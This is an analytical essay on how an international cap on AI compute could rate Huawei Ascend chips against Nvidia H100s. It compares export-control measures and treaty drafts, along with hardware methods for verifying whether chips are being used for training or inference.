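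Rating the chip at the geometric mean of its training and inference ratios makes the two errors proportionally equal. If the ratios differ by a factor of 3.4, the state gets 1.84 times the intended inference capacity and about 54% of the intended training capacity. This rating minimizes the larger of the two errors, but a treaty that used it would still let one side exceed the cap by 84% in inference, which leaves the problem largely unsolved.

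Rating the chips by peak compute gives a ratio of 0.76, so the cap allows 1.32 million 910Cs. They would do as much inference as 1.12 million H100s. They would do as much training as 0.99 million H100s with tuned software, or 0.33 million without it. Peak compute is therefore a very good unit for training when the software is tuned, and it is 12% off for inference.

A rating can also go out of date. A state that buys 4 million 910Cs under a rating of 0.25 and then tunes its software until the training ratio is 0.75 can do as much training as 3 million H100s without buying another chip. A rating of 0.85 avoids this risk unless one of the ratios later rises above 0.85.

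### Blending the ratios for a known mix of work

If the parties know how a state divides its computing between training and inference, they can calculate a rating that is right for that mix. Take an H100 that spends half its time on each. Replacing its inference takes 0.5 ÷ 0.85, or 0.59 of a 910C. Replacing its training takes 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 2 of them. The total is 2.59 910Cs for one H100, so each 910C counts as 0.39. In general, if w is the share of H100 time that goes to inference:

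rating = 1 ÷ (w ÷ inference ratio + (1 − w) ÷ training ratio)

This is a weighted harmonic mean. It is lower than the ordinary average of 0.55 because the slower kind of work takes up most of the chips.

The ordinary average is correct if the shares refer to the Ascend chips' time. A 910C that spends half its hours on each kind of work does 0.425 of an H100's work in inference and 0.125 in training, which adds up to 0.55. A treaty that said only "half training, half inference" could allow 1.82 million 910Cs if inspectors counted 910C hours, or 2.59 million if they counted H100 hours.

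Even a correct blended ratio is accurate only while the mix of training and inference stays the same. The state with 2.59 million 910Cs could do the inference of 2.2 million H100s if it stopped training, or the training of 0.65 million if it stopped serving users. With a training ratio of 0.75, the same blend gives a rating of 0.80, and the corresponding figures are 1.07 million H100s for inference alone and 0.94 million for training alone.

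A state can change its mix of training and inference without moving any hardware. It also has a reason to overstate its share of training when the parties set the rating, because the allowance rises from 1.18 million chips for a state that only runs models to 4 million for one that only trains them.

### States that own both makes

A state with both makes of chip can gain from a blended rating without changing its overall mix by using its H100s for training and its 910Cs for inference, much as DeepSeek reportedly does. Each H100 moved from inference to training this way adds a net 1 − 1 ÷ divergence of an H100's training capacity, which is 0.71 if the training ratio is 0.25 and 0.12 if it is 0.75.

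Suppose the state fills half its allowance with 500,000 H100s and the other half with 1.29 million 910Cs, counted at the blended rating of 0.39. Under the treaty, this fleet counts as 500,000 H100s for training and another 500,000 for inference. But if the state trains only on its H100s and runs models only on its 910Cs, it gets the training of 500,000 H100s and the inference of 1.1 million. To get equal amounts of both, it can move about 545,000 of the 910Cs to training, which gives it 636,000 H100s' worth of each and exceeds the cap by 27%. With a training ratio of 0.75 for the 910C, the excess is 3%.

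A rating of 0.85 removes this gain. Half the allowance then permits 588,000 910Cs, which do as much inference as 500,000 H100s, and the state trains on its H100s. The 910C's weakness in training therefore doesn't affect this state, but it does hurt one that owns only Ascend chips and has to train on them. The effect of a single rating on China would depend on how many Nvidia chips its companies can get, which US export policy partly determines.

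### What happened when the US used one number

US export controls measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score in both formats. An H100 scores 15,824 and a 910C about 12,000, which again gives a ratio of 0.76. According to Compute Law Blog, the main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

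A single ratio can misrepresent a chip such as Nvidia's H20. Fortune (2025) describes the H20 as the company's latest attempt at a processor for China that complied with US law. Its commonly quoted specifications are 148 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368, and 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That is 0.15 times an H100's compute and 1.19 times its bandwidth. Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, called the chip weaker than Nvidia's flagships at training but suitable for inference.

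A cap of one million H100-equivalents measured in TPP would allow 6.7 million H20s, with the combined memory bandwidth of 8 million H100s. Their real advantage in decode would be smaller, because the H20 has so little compute that arithmetic becomes the limit at around 37 requests per batch, compared with about 295 on the H100 (counting only the reading of 8-bit weights). But the H20's divergence on paper is still 8, far above any estimate for an Ascend chip, because Nvidia designed it to fit the rule. Huawei could likewise design chips to fit a cap. It already sells the 950PR and 950DT, which have the same compute and very different memory.

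In April 2025 the US government responded by adding bandwidth as a measure. It told Nvidia that it would need a license to export to China the H20 or any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). Fortune reports that in late July Washington signaled it might allow the sales after all. Trade negotiations explain that reversal better than a change of mind about bandwidth, because later rules and bills kept bandwidth limits.

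| Rule or bill | Limit on TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Link bandwidth, GB/s | Both combined, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act, proposed 2025 | 2,400 or 1,600, depending on density | 1,400 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| SAFE CHIPS Act, proposed | 4,800, or less for dense chips | 4,100 | 1,100 | 5,000 |
| License review for China, January 2026 | 21,000 | 6,500 | – | – |

The first row comes from the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which would have required a license for a chip that reached any one of the limits. The act would have covered the H20 because of the chip's memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. The limits in the second row, from Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*, are just high enough to allow the H20, whose memory and links together move about 4,900 GB/s, under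 the limit of 5,000 GB/s.

The third row shows the policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below both limits. An independent laboratory must confirm each product's specifications, and shipments to China can't exceed half of the units shipped to US customers. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the policy research institute IAPS, links TPP to faster and cheaper training, and bandwidth to larger models and mixture-of-experts designs.

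Nvidia's H200 shows why BIS needed the second limit. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data centre contractor Introl, gives the H200's TPP as 15,832, almost identical to the H100's. But the H200's memory bandwidth is 4.8 TB/s, 43% more than the H100's.

An export threshold can use several measures at once because it only determines whether a given product may be sold. A compute cap limits the total across different chips, so it needs either one common unit or a separate total for each measure.

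### National totals in TPP

The US also tried a national total in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which limited how much computing power American companies could export to most countries. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expressed the quota as 50,000 advanced GPUs, or 100,000 for governments that signed an agreement with Washington.

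Dividing the quota by the H100's score gives 49,900 chips. A country could have bought the same number of H200s and got the memory bandwidth of about 71,500 H100s. The quota was therefore a much tighter limit on training than on decode, even among Nvidia's chips. It didn't need a rating for Ascend chips because it covered only chips under US export law.

The quotas were hardly used in practice. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. It then declined to enforce the rule but left the text in the Code of Federal Regulations for more than a year. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports the formal repeal.

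BIS also issued an interim rule on remote access to GPUs in November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, it requires licenses for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Remote access would also be a problem for a compute cap, because a state can rent chips abroad that a count of its own chips would miss.

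A proposal from Congress comes closer to a cap that covers both makes. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), asked the Commerce Department to limit China's total computing power to 10% of America's, counting both Chinese-made and imported chips. In his letter he named four measures for deciding which individual chips the US may sell: TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. He didn't specify which to use for the national total.

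The choice between compute and bandwidth would affect how much China could import under the cap. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Huawei, using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents measured by compute, or 2.8 million measured by bandwidth. These are about 1% and 3.2% of Nvidia's expected output. If those shares also held for the two countries' totals, imports could make up 9 of the cap's 10 percentage points measured by compute, or 6.8 measured by bandwidth.

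### Treaty drafts that count in H100s

Some proposals avoid an exchange rate by limiting work instead of chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) limits the computing power used to develop any one AI system. A training run of 10²⁴ operations is the same size on 910Cs as on H100s, though it takes longer on 910Cs, so this limit needs no exchange rate. But inspectors have to know what each data centre is running, and drafts that also include a check on hardware tend to use the H100 as a reference again.

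The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires states to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. It names Huawei's CloudMatrix384 as an example of such a cluster. It doesn't limit how many chips a state may own, so an error in the ratio used to convert Huawei chips to H100-equivalents changes which clusters inspectors watch, but not how much computing power a state may have.

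The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits or a TPP of 15,824. Although it uses the term "effective computing capacity", it adds up the chips' theoretical peaks without adjusting for software. Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that operating speed is a chip's most relevant property and that memory matters less. They still add a memory test to prevent illegal training across many small clusters. A group of chips also needs monitoring if its combined memory exceeds 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s.

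For Ascend chips, the memory test turns out to be the one that counts.

| Chip | Largest unmonitored group by compute alone | Largest unmonitored group with the memory test |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 |
| 910C | 21 | 10 |
| 910B2 | 42 | 20 |
| 950DT, 144 GB | 31 | 8 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 |

The memory test in effect rates a 910C at 1.6 H100s, about twice its rating by compute. The draft counts each chip on whichever measure makes it look larger, so it errs toward monitoring too much, which is sensible for a rule about which clusters to inspect. In a cap on total holdings, the same method would limit a 910C owner to 625,000 chips, which even after tuning would have half the training capacity of a million H100s.

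A companion draft, *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, also counts in "H100-equivalents" and defines the unit almost identically (990 TFLOP/s and a TPP of 15,840), but it has no memory test. It would leave 21 Ascend 910Cs unmonitored, about twice the 10 that Scher and colleagues would leave.

The threshold of 16 also depends on an assumption about number formats. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations, the level at which training needs approval, in 7.3 days if they trained in FP8 at 50% utilization. The 910C doesn't support FP8, and in BF16 at the same utilization, 21 of these chips would take about 15 days and 10 would take about 31. The rating by compute therefore still overstates the 910C's training speed, even without counting any difference in software.

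### Why the parties might accept one ratio anyway

A single ratio is simple because inspectors would only need to identify and count the chips, not find out what each one was doing. Monitoring how chips are used is much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues expect that reliable checks on use would at first require inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips.

The ratio may also be a smaller source of error than the chip count. Moolenaar's letter cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the projection covered chips that China could make by itself, and Huawei's actual output relied heavily on stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts. Still, the fourfold gap between them is larger than even the untuned divergence of 3.4.

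This argument weakens once a treaty has inspectors. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each state would have 120 days to register the location, type and quantity of the chips in its clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days after that. Intelligence agencies can also probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to the draft's commentary. In the opening example, a rating of 0.25 gives the Ascend state 2.4 million H100s' worth of extra inference. To gain that much by cheating, it would have to hide about 240 data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Once chips are registered, the error in the rating could easily be larger than any error in the count.

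Better software is the strongest reason to think one ratio could work. At a divergence of 1.13, the worst error in the example is about 13%, roughly the same as the disagreement among published figures for the 910C's peak compute. A treaty that used TPP as its unit would have errors of that size anyway. But the 1.13 depends on one tuned training run on one supernode, and it doesn't cover chips like the 950DT, whose memory is fast relative to its compute.

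### Bargaining over the rating

A high rating for Ascend chips favors the state that uses Nvidia's chips, and a low rating favors the state that uses Huawei's. In the example, a rating of 0.25 allows 2.8 million more 910Cs than a rating of 0.85. That is almost two years of Huawei's total output at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026.

The ratio could also determine whether the cap restricts China at all. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will have made about 2.3 million Ascend chips in 2025 and 2026 combined. If each counted as a 910C, a ratio of 0.85 would put China at nearly twice its allowance, even without counting its Nvidia chips. At 0.25, the same Ascend chips would use just over half of the allowance.

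Each side could support its preferred number with real measurements. American negotiators could cite Huawei's own inference results, and Chinese negotiators could cite the slow training runs. A rating based on tests would also give Huawei and its customers a reason to submit untuned software and keep their best kernels private until after the agreement is signed. Normally, they have an incentive to publish the highest figures they can.

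Basing the rating on peak compute reduces the room for this but doesn't eliminate it. CSET found that Huawei began counting vector units with the 910B. If Huawei stopped counting them, that chip's stated peak would fall by about 6%, and its owner could hold about 6% more chips. A treaty could prevent this by defining which units count. It is harder to write a rule for chips whose speed doesn't rise in proportion as the number format shrinks. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 40,000 at 16 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits, and Scher and colleagues don't specify in their draft's definition which figure to use.

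The parties could choose a ratio based on the cap's purpose. If they mainly want to stop anyone from training a more dangerous model, they could rate chips by training speed, and an error in inference may be tolerable. But the other state would have to accept that a rival using Ascend chips could run several times as many copies of existing models, with whatever economic or military value those have. If the parties mainly want to limit how many AI systems each side can run, they would naturally use the inference ratio, but a state that has only Ascend chips will object that it can hardly train at all.

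The agreed ratio may be hard to change. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the treaty's technical body could update most definitions, but the United States and China could each veto a change. The body's director could change key thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless both governments approved. Under a cap with the same procedure, China could block a higher rating for Ascend chips after its training software improved, and the United States could block a lower one if new Nvidia software left them further behind.

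## Separate ratings for each class of work

A treaty doesn't need a single rating for the 910C. It could rate the chip separately for training and inference, cap the physical resources that chips contain, or leave the hardware unrated and limit training runs. Each option can be tested on the example of the million H100s, in which one state holds H100s and the other holds 910Cs. A 910C does 0.85 of an H100's work in inference. In training, it does 0.25 before engineers tune the software and 0.75 afterwards.

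The designs differ most in what inspectors must verify. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, distinguishes completeness (finding all the chips) from correctness (checking that they do what their owner declared). Capping chips or their resources requires only completeness, while rating clusters by use or limiting training runs requires both.

### Counting every chip against two caps

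In the simplest design, every chip counts against both a training cap and an inference cap. An H100 counts as one unit under each, while a 910C counts as 0.25 of a unit under the training cap and 0.85 under the inference cap. Inspectors don't have to find out what a chip is being used for, because the treaty counts it as if it did both jobs full time.

If both caps are one million, the training cap allows 4 million 910Cs and the inference cap allows 1.18 million. The state has to respect both, so it may hold only 1.18 million, and the training cap has no effect. A single rating of 0.85 would give the same result, with the same shortfall in training.

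If the caps on training and inference are equal, only a chip's higher ratio limits how many a state can hold. For example, if the ratings for Nvidia's H20 were its ratios to the H100 in compute and memory bandwidth, a state could hold 0.84 million H20s, against 6.7 million under a cap on compute alone. But a single cap that rated each chip at its higher ratio would set the same limit with less paperwork.

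Two caps add something only if they differ. Suppose the parties worry more about training, and set the training cap at 1 million and the inference cap at 2 million:

| Fleet | Chips allowed, millions | Training, millions of H100s | Inference, millions of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 910Cs, rated 0.25 for training | 2.35 | 0.59 | 2.00 |
| 910Cs, rated 0.75 for training | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
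| 0.58 million H100s and 1.67 million 910Cs, rated 0.25 for training | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The training cap now limits the H100 state, and the inference cap limits the state with untuned 910Cs. The H100 state may object that its rival gets twice as much inference. The best reply is that it can reach both caps, like the mixed fleet in the last row, by trading some of its H100s for chips stronger in inference.

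Tuning is a harder problem. If software tuning raises the 910C's real training ratio to 0.75 while its rating stays at 0.25, the state's 2.35 million chips can do as much training as 1.76 million H100s. The parties could prevent this by rating the chip at 0.75 from the start, but until the state has tuned its software, its 1.33 million chips would do only as much training as 0.33 million H100s.

### Capping compute, bandwidth and links

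A treaty could avoid performance ratios by capping the total peak compute, memory bandwidth and link speed that a state owns. If each cap equals the total for a million H100s, the compute cap allows 1.32 million 910Cs, the link speed cap 1.29 million and the memory bandwidth cap 1.05 million. The state could therefore own at most 1.05 million 910Cs, which would match 0.89 million H100s in inference and 0.26 million in training, or 0.79 million in training after tuning.

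The Ascend state ends up below the H100 state in both kinds of work, and its representatives would surely point this out. In return, it gets a limit that the H100 state can't tighten by citing a new benchmark. The H100 state benefits too, because the Ascend state can't loosen the limit with better software. Tuning can still raise the 910Cs' output, but in this example never above that of the million H100s.

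Resource caps are most restrictive for chips that have much more of one resource than of the others, relative to the H100. Huawei gives both versions of the Ascend 950 a link speed of 2 TB/s, more than twice the H100's 900 GB/s. The link cap therefore allows only 0.45 million of either version, which in total have 0.23 million H100s' worth of 8-bit compute. Such caps would give Huawei a reason to design chips with the same proportions of compute, memory bandwidth and link speed as the H100, whether or not that suited its customers.

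### Rating clusters by their declared use

A more precise design has each state declare every cluster as either training or inference, and rates the cluster's chips only for that use. Suppose both states split their allowance evenly. The H100 state assigns 500,000 chips to each use, while the Ascend state may hold 2 million 910Cs for training and 588,000 for inference. Both states then have exactly the training capacity of 500,000 H100s and the inference capacity of another 500,000.

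This lasts only while the clusters do what their owners declared:

| Fleet | If every cluster trains, millions of H100s | If every cluster runs inference, millions of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.59 million 910Cs, rated 0.25 for training | 0.65 | 2.20 |
| 1.25 million 910Cs, rated 0.75 for training | 0.94 | 1.07 |

Separate ratings achieve no more than a blended rating would if inspectors can't detect when a state switches a cluster from its declared class of work to the other. The H100 state can double its training by secretly switching its inference clusters to training, while the Ascend state with untuned software adds only 29%. The Ascend state gains far more by declaring clusters for training and then running inference on them, but researchers have mostly tested ways to detect the opposite, training hidden in inference.

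Separate ratings also cause trouble when a state honestly changes how it uses its chips. According to ITPro's *Why networking is just as important as compute in AI data centers*, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put training at about 60% of data centre expenses and expect as little as 20% by 2032. If the Ascend state's allowance followed that shift, its permitted fleet would shrink from 2.87 million 910Cs to 1.74 million. The state would have to give up 1.1 million working chips or keep calling them training chips. A treaty could let it switch them off instead. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for inspectors to confirm continually that chips are off when the inspectors can't verify how the chips are used.

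### Limiting training runs

The last design limits the number of operations in a training run and doesn't rate hardware, so it has no exchange error. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the count is the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total operations in the format used, so a state can't reduce it by changing number formats.

However, the design does almost nothing to limit national capacity. At 375 TFLOP/s per chip, Meta's rate in training Llama 3.1, a million H100s could complete a run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 44 minutes if they shared the work perfectly. A million 910Cs would take about three hours before tuning and one hour after it. A state with the H100s could do 32 such runs a day without breaking the limit, and it could run as much inference as it liked.

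Supporters can fairly reply that they want to prevent one very large run, and that thousands of small runs don't add up to a frontier model if they are separate. But a state could divide a large project into stages, each below the limit and each starting from the model the last one produced. The draft therefore sets a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of models that predate the agreement. Any run above 10²² also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who have seen the code and data.

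### Where training ends and inference begins

Rating clusters by use and limiting runs both need a definition of training, and the obvious ones don't fit how companies now build models.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the system adjusts the model to favor the better ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes how it can take up most of the compute. The paper considers a service that generates 64 or 128 answers to each question and uses the best one or the most common answer. To imitate that service directly, developers would have to generate 64 or 128 complete attempts for every training prompt, while the paper's method needs only four.

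Suppose that generating attempts takes 80% of an H100's time in such a run. The weighted harmonic mean then gives the 910C a blended rating of 0.57 of an H100 before tuning, which matches neither class's rating. If the state declared the cluster as training and got the rating of 0.25, it could hold 2.3 times as many chips as the blended rating would allow.

A limit on operations has the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues define a training run to include reinforcement learning, but it is unclear from their definition whether the generated attempts count. Each token takes two operations per active parameter to generate and six to train on, so if developers generate eight tokens for each one they train on, generation takes 16 of every 22 operations. If only the updates were counted, a run that reached the limit would have used 3.7 times as many operations as the limit allows.

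Synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another) makes training and inference even harder to separate, because the text may be written months earlier in another building. For *RODS* (2026), a study of training models to use software tools, eight A100s did the training while another eight ran a larger model that wrote new exercises, and both groups used the same number of GPU-hours. The share of compute spent on generating data varies widely. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 3,500 H100-hours for generating tasks and environments, on top of about 61,000 for the experiments.

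The 910C generates text at 0.85 of an H100's speed, whether the text goes to a customer or into a training set. A treaty could therefore rate all generation as inference wherever it happens, and the exchange rate between the chips would not depend on the text's purpose, which no meter can detect. This removes most of the difficulty for ratings, but it doesn't help with a ban on training, where the parties care about that purpose.

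### Whether prefill and decode need their own ratings

Prefill is part of inference but needs a lot of compute, as training does, while decode often depends on memory bandwidth. Rating prefill as a third class would not be worth the effort for the 910C, since Huawei's tests against the H100 gave ratios of 0.90 for prefill and 0.89 for decode. The difference was modest in DeepSeek's comparison of the 950DT with the B200, which gave 0.37 for prefill and about 0.3 for decode.

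The case for three classes (training, prefill and decode) is that some operators buy different chips for the two stages of inference. Measured by 8-bit compute for prefill and memory bandwidth for decode, a 950PR is equivalent to 0.51 of an H100 in prefill and 0.48 in decode, while a 950DT is equivalent to 0.51 and 1.19. If H100s spend half their time on each stage, the blended inference ratings are 0.49 for the 950PR and 0.71 for the 950DT. Under a cap that used these blended ratings, a state that ran only prefill on its 950PRs and only decode on its 950DTs could do about 28% more inference than the cap was meant to allow.

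These ratios are theoretical, and the real gain would probably be smaller. But Huawei markets one version for prefill and the other for decode, so under a treaty with a single inference class, its customers would get this gain by using the chips as recommended. A simpler remedy than adding a third class is to rate each chip model by the inference stage it handles better. This overstates the 950DT's prefill performance, but inspectors would not have to distinguish prefill from decode.

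### Reading a chip's power supply

Physical measurements can distinguish training from inference. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, a brief, quieter phase in which the chip changes the model's parameters.

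They then disguised the training in four ways, which reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. When tested on each disguise after training on the others, a classifier caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed inference with small LoRA updates, which change only a few added parameters, and the classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to check for the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%.

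Classifiers can mistake prefill for training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to new recordings from an H200. The one hardened against disguises labeled every recording of honest prefill as training. The original version mislabeled only 2.4% of prefill, but it completely missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. If a country dedicated hundreds of thousands of 950PRs to prefill, inspectors using the hardened classifier could falsely accuse it every day, while those using the original could miss real violations.

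Kimpson's own method learns from recordings of the work that the operator has declared and flags anything else, so it doesn't need to know what training looks like. In tests with a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of training recordings, disguised or not, and detected all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It accepted prefill once the recordings it learned from included some.

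The weakness is in those recordings. If the operator secretly trains while inspectors make them, the monitor can learn to accept training, with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and later test the monitor with work it should flag. Recordings also become less reliable over time. In a rough check, a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary decode from other days.

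The method also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of which the chip spent idle. At that rate, probes on a million chips would raise more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could monitor a random sample instead. If a hidden run used 10,000 of the million chips, 500 probes would have a 99% chance of covering at least one of them, as long as the operator didn't know which chips had probes.

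### Meters and counters

A meter for a whole building is cheaper. During synchronized training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so a data centre's power draw rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a facility and developed a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of inference-only periods.

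An operator can blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each training step. The strongest version of this tactic hid 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected 87% of runs over a full day. The tactic also made training less efficient, and a small test model needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. When the team combined evidence over a day, three of 2,000 simulated honest days raised a false alarm. For 100 data centres, that would be about one false alarm a week, which is far more manageable than the number chip-level probes would produce.

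The team had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility, so these rates could be quite different in practice. They also warn that servers dedicated to prefill, and large batches of inference with no user waiting, may have a similar rhythm. Companies often make synthetic data in such batches. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, though inspectors could put a second meter on the battery.

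Power draw is a much worse measure of how much computation took place, which matters for a limit on training runs. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured A100s and calculated how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could not rule out. In the worst case, this was 1.16 times the chip's whole declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

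With the tightest extra checks, including rerunning the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. If that also held for a million H100s, the chips could still perform 5×10²⁴ hidden operations a day, enough for five training runs at the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors couldn't rule out this hidden work by adding up electricity use, so they would have to recognize it as training.

Chips also have counters for their own power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these counters to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across nine kinds of Nvidia GPU. Accuracy was 43% to 87% against the hardest disguises, which an attacker designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier. The method needs tamper-resistant hardware, because the operator controls the software that reads the counters and could report false values.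 A clamp around a power cable doesn't rely on that software, but it has to be guarded.

### Limits on the links

Inspectors could also make a switch from inference to training physically difficult. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring compute, notes that large training runs depend heavily on fast links between chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to restrict those links. One puts a fixed group of chips in a pod with fast links inside it and very slow links to the outside. The other sets an adjustable cap on the number of linked chips or on their total bandwidth.

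In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea of limiting traffic between servers, using two servers with two A100s each. Training sent between 1 and 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would have let text, image and video generation continue and made training impractically slow. Loading a model briefly exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for that.

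The researchers also tried DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. This cut the traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges were still easy to detect. Reinforcement learning and LoRA remain open problems because they may need far less traffic. The prototype also relied on the operator's own software to report the traffic, so a dishonest operator could have falsified the reports.

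The size of the pod matters for a treaty that covers both Huawei and Nvidia chips. Huawei got its best inference results by spreading one model over 160 910Cs in a supernode, so a limit that preserved this performance would have to apply outside the supernode. At the highest reported training speed for the 910C, the supernode's 384 chips could complete 10²⁴ operations in about four months without sending any data outside it. An eight-chip H100 server would take more than ten years to do the same work.

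Nvidia's users couldn't claim innocence on that basis, because they also spread large mixture-of-experts models over many servers. A 72-chip Blackwell rack running at 35% of its peak could finish the same run in six months. A fair limit would have to restrict both training within large Huawei or Nvidia pods and traffic between pods. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes throttling each pod's traffic and assigning users' requests to pods at random. Random assignment would make it harder to use the requests to coordinate hidden work between pods, but it wouldn't stop a training run that fits inside one pod.

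### Logs, and chips that nobody declared

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes logging a hash (a short code computed from the data) of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. An auditor could later ask the operator for the data, confirm that it matches the hash, and rerun a sample of the declared work. This would make it harder to get a model trained in a hidden run out of the data centre, though it wouldn't directly prevent the run.

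Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that equipment for tapping traffic at a data centre's outer boundary would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself. Tapping the much heavier traffic between chips would be harder.

Other proposed signals for telling training from inference are less promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges number formats unreliable, since some developers train in 8-bit formats. It considers monitoring changes to a model's weights in memory more feasible, with a timeline of about three years. This would measure something close to what defines training, but it would also give inspectors a view of the weights, which companies and governments guard closely.

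All the hardware tests described here used Nvidia chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends signals that are consistent across accelerator makes, which favors traffic and facility power over a manufacturer's counters. Kimpson's method should also transfer fairly well because inspectors record the reference on the chip they will monitor. For the Ascend state, inspectors would also have to test the opposite deception, in which a declared training cluster runs inference.

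None of these checks helps with a site that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that spreading training over many small clusters poses a problem for methods that rely on monitoring chips, and suggests whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip as alternatives. Parshall calculates that even 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as some 20 American homes. Utilities could usually spot that load if it had its own meter, but not if it shared a large factory's meter. Searching the United States for such sites could take tens of thousands of inspections a year, roughly as many as the country's workplace safety agency already makes. Every design here would require these searches, including the ones that ignore how chips are used.

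### Error, inspection and dispute

| Design | Ascend state's training, millions of H100s | Ascend state's inference, millions of H100s | What inspectors must check | Main source of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal caps | 0.29–0.88 | 1.00 | Number and type of chips | The higher ratio |
| Training cap of 1 million, inference cap of 2 million | 0.59–1.00 | 1.13–2.00 | Number and type of chips | Both ratios and the gap between the caps |
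| Caps on physical resources | 0.26–0.79 | 0.89 | Number of chips and their specifications | Which arithmetic units and formats count |
| Clusters rated by use, half for each | 0.50 | 0.50, or up to 2.20 after a secret switch | What each cluster does, continuously | Both ratios, the definition of training and the meaning of alarms |
| Limit on each training run | No overall limit | No limit | Every large run, and any hidden ones | What counts as one run |

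Rating clusters by use gives the smallest error in theory but leaves the most room for dispute. An alarm under Kimpson's method shows only that a chip did something its owner hadn't declared, which might be training, a weather model or a software fault. The accused state would have to open the cluster to inspection to prove its innocence, and a rival could use repeated alarms to learn how that state runs its data centres.

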